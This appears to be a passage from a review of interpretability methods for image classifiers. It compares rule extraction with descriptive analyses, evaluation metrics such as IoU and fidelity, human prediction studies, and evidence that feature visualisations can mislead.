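An extracted rule can run in place of part of a network, while a descriptive analysis only identifies what the parts respond to. Some methods fall in between. A formula describing a unit makes a true-or-false prediction at every pixel but doesn't replace any part of the network. Researchers also turned their description of InceptionV1's curve circuit into a working program. The table compares seven methods by what each one keeps and how researchers checked it.

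| Method | What a symbol stands for | Position and graded strength | Part of the network covered | Agreement with the network | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits read from weights | A unit that people have named | Keeps both | A few neighbouring layers, strongest weights only | Several kinds of evidence, no single score | Yes, for a few circuits |
| Unit formulas | A concept that people have labelled | Match pixel by pixel, but ignore relations between parts and lose strength | One unit | IoU, mean 0.099 | Altered pictures only |
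| M-of-N rules | A unit or pixel above or below a cut-off | Keep position, lose strength | One layer at a time | 98.7% for short final-layer rules on MNIST | Rules replaced the final layer |
| Logic programs | A unit's whole map, above or below a cut-off | Lose both | From a chosen layer to the label | Fidelity, 94% on three road scenes | No |
| Logic gate networks | A bit from the picture or from another gate | Keep position; the trained network has no graded values | All of it | Exact by design | No, but proofs are possible for small networks |
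| Region interactions | A region of one picture | Keep both, for that picture | The output as a whole | R² of 0.997 on masked versions | Masks regions, does not locate the units responsible |
| Activation swaps | A variable in a rule that researchers wrote | Keep both | The parts matched with the rule | 88.8% of swaps on familiar grids | Yes |

Townsend and colleagues argue that the rules in their logic programs faithfully represent how the network "thinks". Their evidence is that the rules and the network often give the same answers, but two systems can agree for different reasons. They also suggest a more modest use for the rules, as a guide to which of a layer's hundreds of filters are worth inspecting. That seems sensible, although someone would still have to check the selected filters, because a decision tree can choose one that the network ignores.

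### An illustration with one street scene

In an invented example, a network that distinguishes streets, forest roads and deserts classifies a photograph of parked cars in front of a row of shops as "street".

In a circuit description, a car unit might have positive weights for windows at the top of its grid and for wheels at the bottom. These weights explain how the network detects the cars and why it should respond more weakly to an upside-down car. But the description ends several layers before the label, so it does not show whether the cars affected the answer "street".

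A formula for the same unit might be "(car OR bus) AND NOT road", with an IoU of 0.12. It roughly indicates where the unit will be active in other photographs, but it doesn't include wheels or windows, and a unit that matched stored templates of vehicles could have the same formula. The formula also depends on the labels. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that the usual connectives cannot make a formula true at a pixel where none of its concepts is present. If the unit also responds to shop awnings and nobody has labelled awnings, no formula can include them directly.

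A logic program might contain the rule "street if cars and not trees". Unlike the circuit and the formula, it predicts a label, so anyone can test it on new photographs. The rule would not apply to a photograph of cars parked beside trees, and another rule would have to supply the label. The program gives the same label whether the cars are on the road or pasted into the sky, as long as the car unit's total stays above its cut-off.

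To measure a region interaction, a researcher would hide the cars, the shops or both. Suppose the log odds of "street" are 0 with both hidden, 0.5 with either one visible and 3 with both visible. The AND effect is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 2, so cars and shops together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. This result applies to one photograph and doesn't identify the units that combine the two regions. Some of the effect may come from the way log odds compare "street" with the other labels.

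All four descriptions could be true of the same network on ordinary photographs, but they make different predictions for unusual ones. The formula predicts that the unit will be active for a car on its roof, because the word "car" still applies, while the circuit predicts a weaker response. Turning one car over in the photograph would test both predictions.

### Scores that measure different things

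A mean IoU of 0.099 and a fidelity of 94 per cent can't be compared directly because they measure different things. IoU measures how much a unit's active area overlaps with regions that people have labelled. Fidelity measures how often a program's answers match the network's, while accuracy measures how often answers match the correct labels.

Fidelity also counts pixels where both the rule and the unit are inactive as agreement, while IoU ignores them, so the rule "never active" can agree with a unit on 99.5 per cent of pixels and still have an IoU of 0. A perfect copy of a network always reaches the maximum fidelity of 100 per cent, but a unit that detects streets perfectly can have a low IoU if the threshold keeps only its strongest activations.

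*Network Dissection* (2017) notes that two representations can be equally good at telling classes apart and still differ greatly in how well their units match human concepts. For example, the two hidden units from the first section are enough to name every colour and shape correctly, but neither matches the label "blue" or "circle" exactly. A classifier can therefore be accurate even if its units have low IoU with human concepts and are hard to name.

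### Metrics that miss a wrong explanation

Even for explanations of single units, some scores hardly change when the explanation becomes wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that is active for pets and a set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the unit's active pictures that the explanation covers. "Animal" has perfect recall, although it also covers the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Precision is the share of the explanation's pictures on which the unit is active. "Dog" has perfect precision, although it misses the cat. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

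They turned this idea into two tests. One removes a random half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the explanation too narrow. The other adds about as many false labels as there are true ones, which makes it too broad. A useful metric should fall in both cases. The table shows how often it did for some of the 18 metrics, averaged over several vision and language settings:

| Metric | Score fell after removing labels | Score fell after adding labels |
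|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

"Accuracy" here means how often the concept and the unit agree, regardless of the network's final prediction. It is a poor measure for units that are rarely active. If a concept appears in one picture in 2,000 and the unit matches it perfectly, doubling the concept's labels lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, but lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues ignored changes of 0.001 or less, so accuracy would fail their test on this unit.

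Correlation, IoU and three other metrics passed both tests. This supports using IoU for unit formulas, but passing is only a minimum requirement. IoU can still leave a unit's meaning unclear. For La Rosa and Gilpin's AlexNet unit, formulas about roads and floors scored almost the same.

The names in logic programs are less well supported. NeSyFOLD scores a concept by the share of a unit's active area that it covers, which is recall. Townsend and colleagues chose names by looking at the ten pictures that activated each unit most. Oikarinen and colleagues show that checking a description against such pictures also amounts to measuring recall. If all ten pictures show crowded streets, "crowd", "street" and "outdoors" fit them equally well, and the procedure does not penalise the broadest name.

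Oikarinen and colleagues did not test extracted rules, but fidelity has the same weakness as accuracy when it is measured for one rare label. The rule that never predicts person 32 agrees with the network on most inputs because the network rarely predicts that label.

In another experiment, they used units whose meaning they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. The correlation metric averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67, where 1 is a perfect ranking. They suspect that correlation did better because it uses the unit's graded activations, while IoU depends on a cut-off that may not suit every unit. Binarisation thus seems to make explanations harder to judge, as well as making rules less exact.

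They also recommend evaluating an explanation on data that were not used to find it. The R² of 0.997 for region interactions does not meet this standard, because the researchers fitted the effects to the same outputs they used to calculate it.

### People's predictions from example pictures

A description should help people predict what a unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were either photographs or feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate a unit.

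Ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, and they answered faster with photographs. Without reference pictures, they scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. It also found that units researchers had chosen as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones, which counts against the suspicion that published examples are unusually clear.

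The task was easy by design, though, because the new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same kind of task on 767 units from nine networks and found scores of around 80 per cent with photographs. They then ran a harder version on units from two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on pictures paired with text, taking the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of each unit's activations instead of the very top. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic images they fell close to chance.

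This adds to the doubts about the names in ERIC's programs. Each name comes from the ten pictures that activate a unit most strongly, but the literal it labels is true of far more than the top 1 per cent of pictures.

Even the easy scores may exaggerate what people understood. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. People still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for ResNet-50. They could rule out one of the new photographs because it resembled the weakly activating references, without knowing what the unit detects. For a vision transformer the figure was 53.6 per cent, so raw scores from different networks are not directly comparable.

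Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. Participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new picture, or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, so the results are weak evidence about convolutional networks. Participants' confidence may be a poor guide to how well they understand a feature, since they felt surest of their descriptions for DINOv2, the model with the lowest score on the clicking task.

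### Feature visualisations that mislead

Feature visualisations were one of the seven kinds of evidence for InceptionV1's curve units. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that such images can be unrelated to what a unit does on photographs. They built a circuit of six units, one of which detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. The circuit passes on the activation of a feather unit for photographs and of a donut unit for synthetic images. A researcher who visualises the circuit's output therefore sees a donut, although the output unit responds to feathers in photographs. Adding such circuits throughout InceptionV1's last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

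Most studies use networks that nobody is likely to have tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made a visualisation for each class and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. If a visualisation of "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the activations from a visualisation were no more similar to those from photographs of its class than the activations from photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

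This is good evidence against using final-layer visualisations to explain how the network processes photographs. It is weaker evidence about the curve units, because Geirhos and colleagues did not run this check on visualisations of early units. The case for those units also rests on photographs, artificial curves and weights, and would hold without the visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside other methods.

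A more general problem is that the input that activates a unit most does not determine how the unit responds to other inputs. The car unit from the first section computes an AND, an any-two-of-three rule or an OR, depending on its threshold, but a picture with wheels, windows and body always gives the highest activation. A perfect visualisation would therefore show the same complete car for all three rules, and a reader couldn't work out from it whether wheels alone are enough to activate the unit.

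Geirhos and colleagues prove a broad version of this. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are, but knows nothing else about the unit except that it belongs to a neural network. They can't guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than they would get by always guessing halfway between the two values. The proof concerns the worst case, so real units may be more predictable, as the 82 per cent in the easy task suggests. But the extra predictability has to come from facts about the unit that the visualisation doesn't show.

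### Studies that come close to a direct comparison

No published study seems to have given people extracted rules and descriptive explanations of the same network and measured which helped them more. The closest is *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Its method adds up the contributions of the features that feed a classifier's final layer, largest first, until the total gives the network's original answer. It then turns each selected feature into a true-or-false condition with its own threshold for each class. Finally, it blurs parts of the picture to find a region that makes the condition false when blurred.

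The researchers compared VisionLogic's explanations with those of two descriptive methods, ACE and CRAFT, which find recurring visual concepts in a network's activations. The 465 participants studied pictures with the network's answers and an explanation, then tried to predict its answers on new pictures. VisionLogic scored higher than both alternatives on all three pairs of animals, and significantly higher on two of them. ACE was barely useful, scoring 1.01 for huskies and wolves and 0.96 for otters and beavers against a baseline of 1.00.

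However, participants saw marked regions of pictures, not the conditions as written rules. The result favours VisionLogic's way of choosing what to show people, but it doesn't show whether a written rule such as "street if cars and not trees" would have helped them more than a picture of a car.

Geng and colleagues also found that a feature can be active without being selected by their method to explain an answer. In ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, one feature met its threshold in 93.0 per cent of the pictures assigned to a class, but the method selected it in only 9.3 per cent. A rule learned from activity alone could include this feature because it is nearly always active for that class. The feature may still contribute to the answer when it isn't selected, since the method stops adding features once it has reproduced the answer. To find out, researchers would have to set the feature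 to zero and see whether the answer changes.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a study that could be adapted to compare extracted rules directly with example pictures. The study divided 125 people into groups and asked them to predict a classifier's output. Some groups received explanations that combine 8, 16 or 32 named concepts in a weighted sum, and another received ten example pictures for a class. The adapted study would replace the weighted sums with extracted rules. Its test pictures would have to include scrambled scenes and pictures that produce moderate activations, because on ordinary photographs with extreme activations a reader can often predict correctly from a wrong description.
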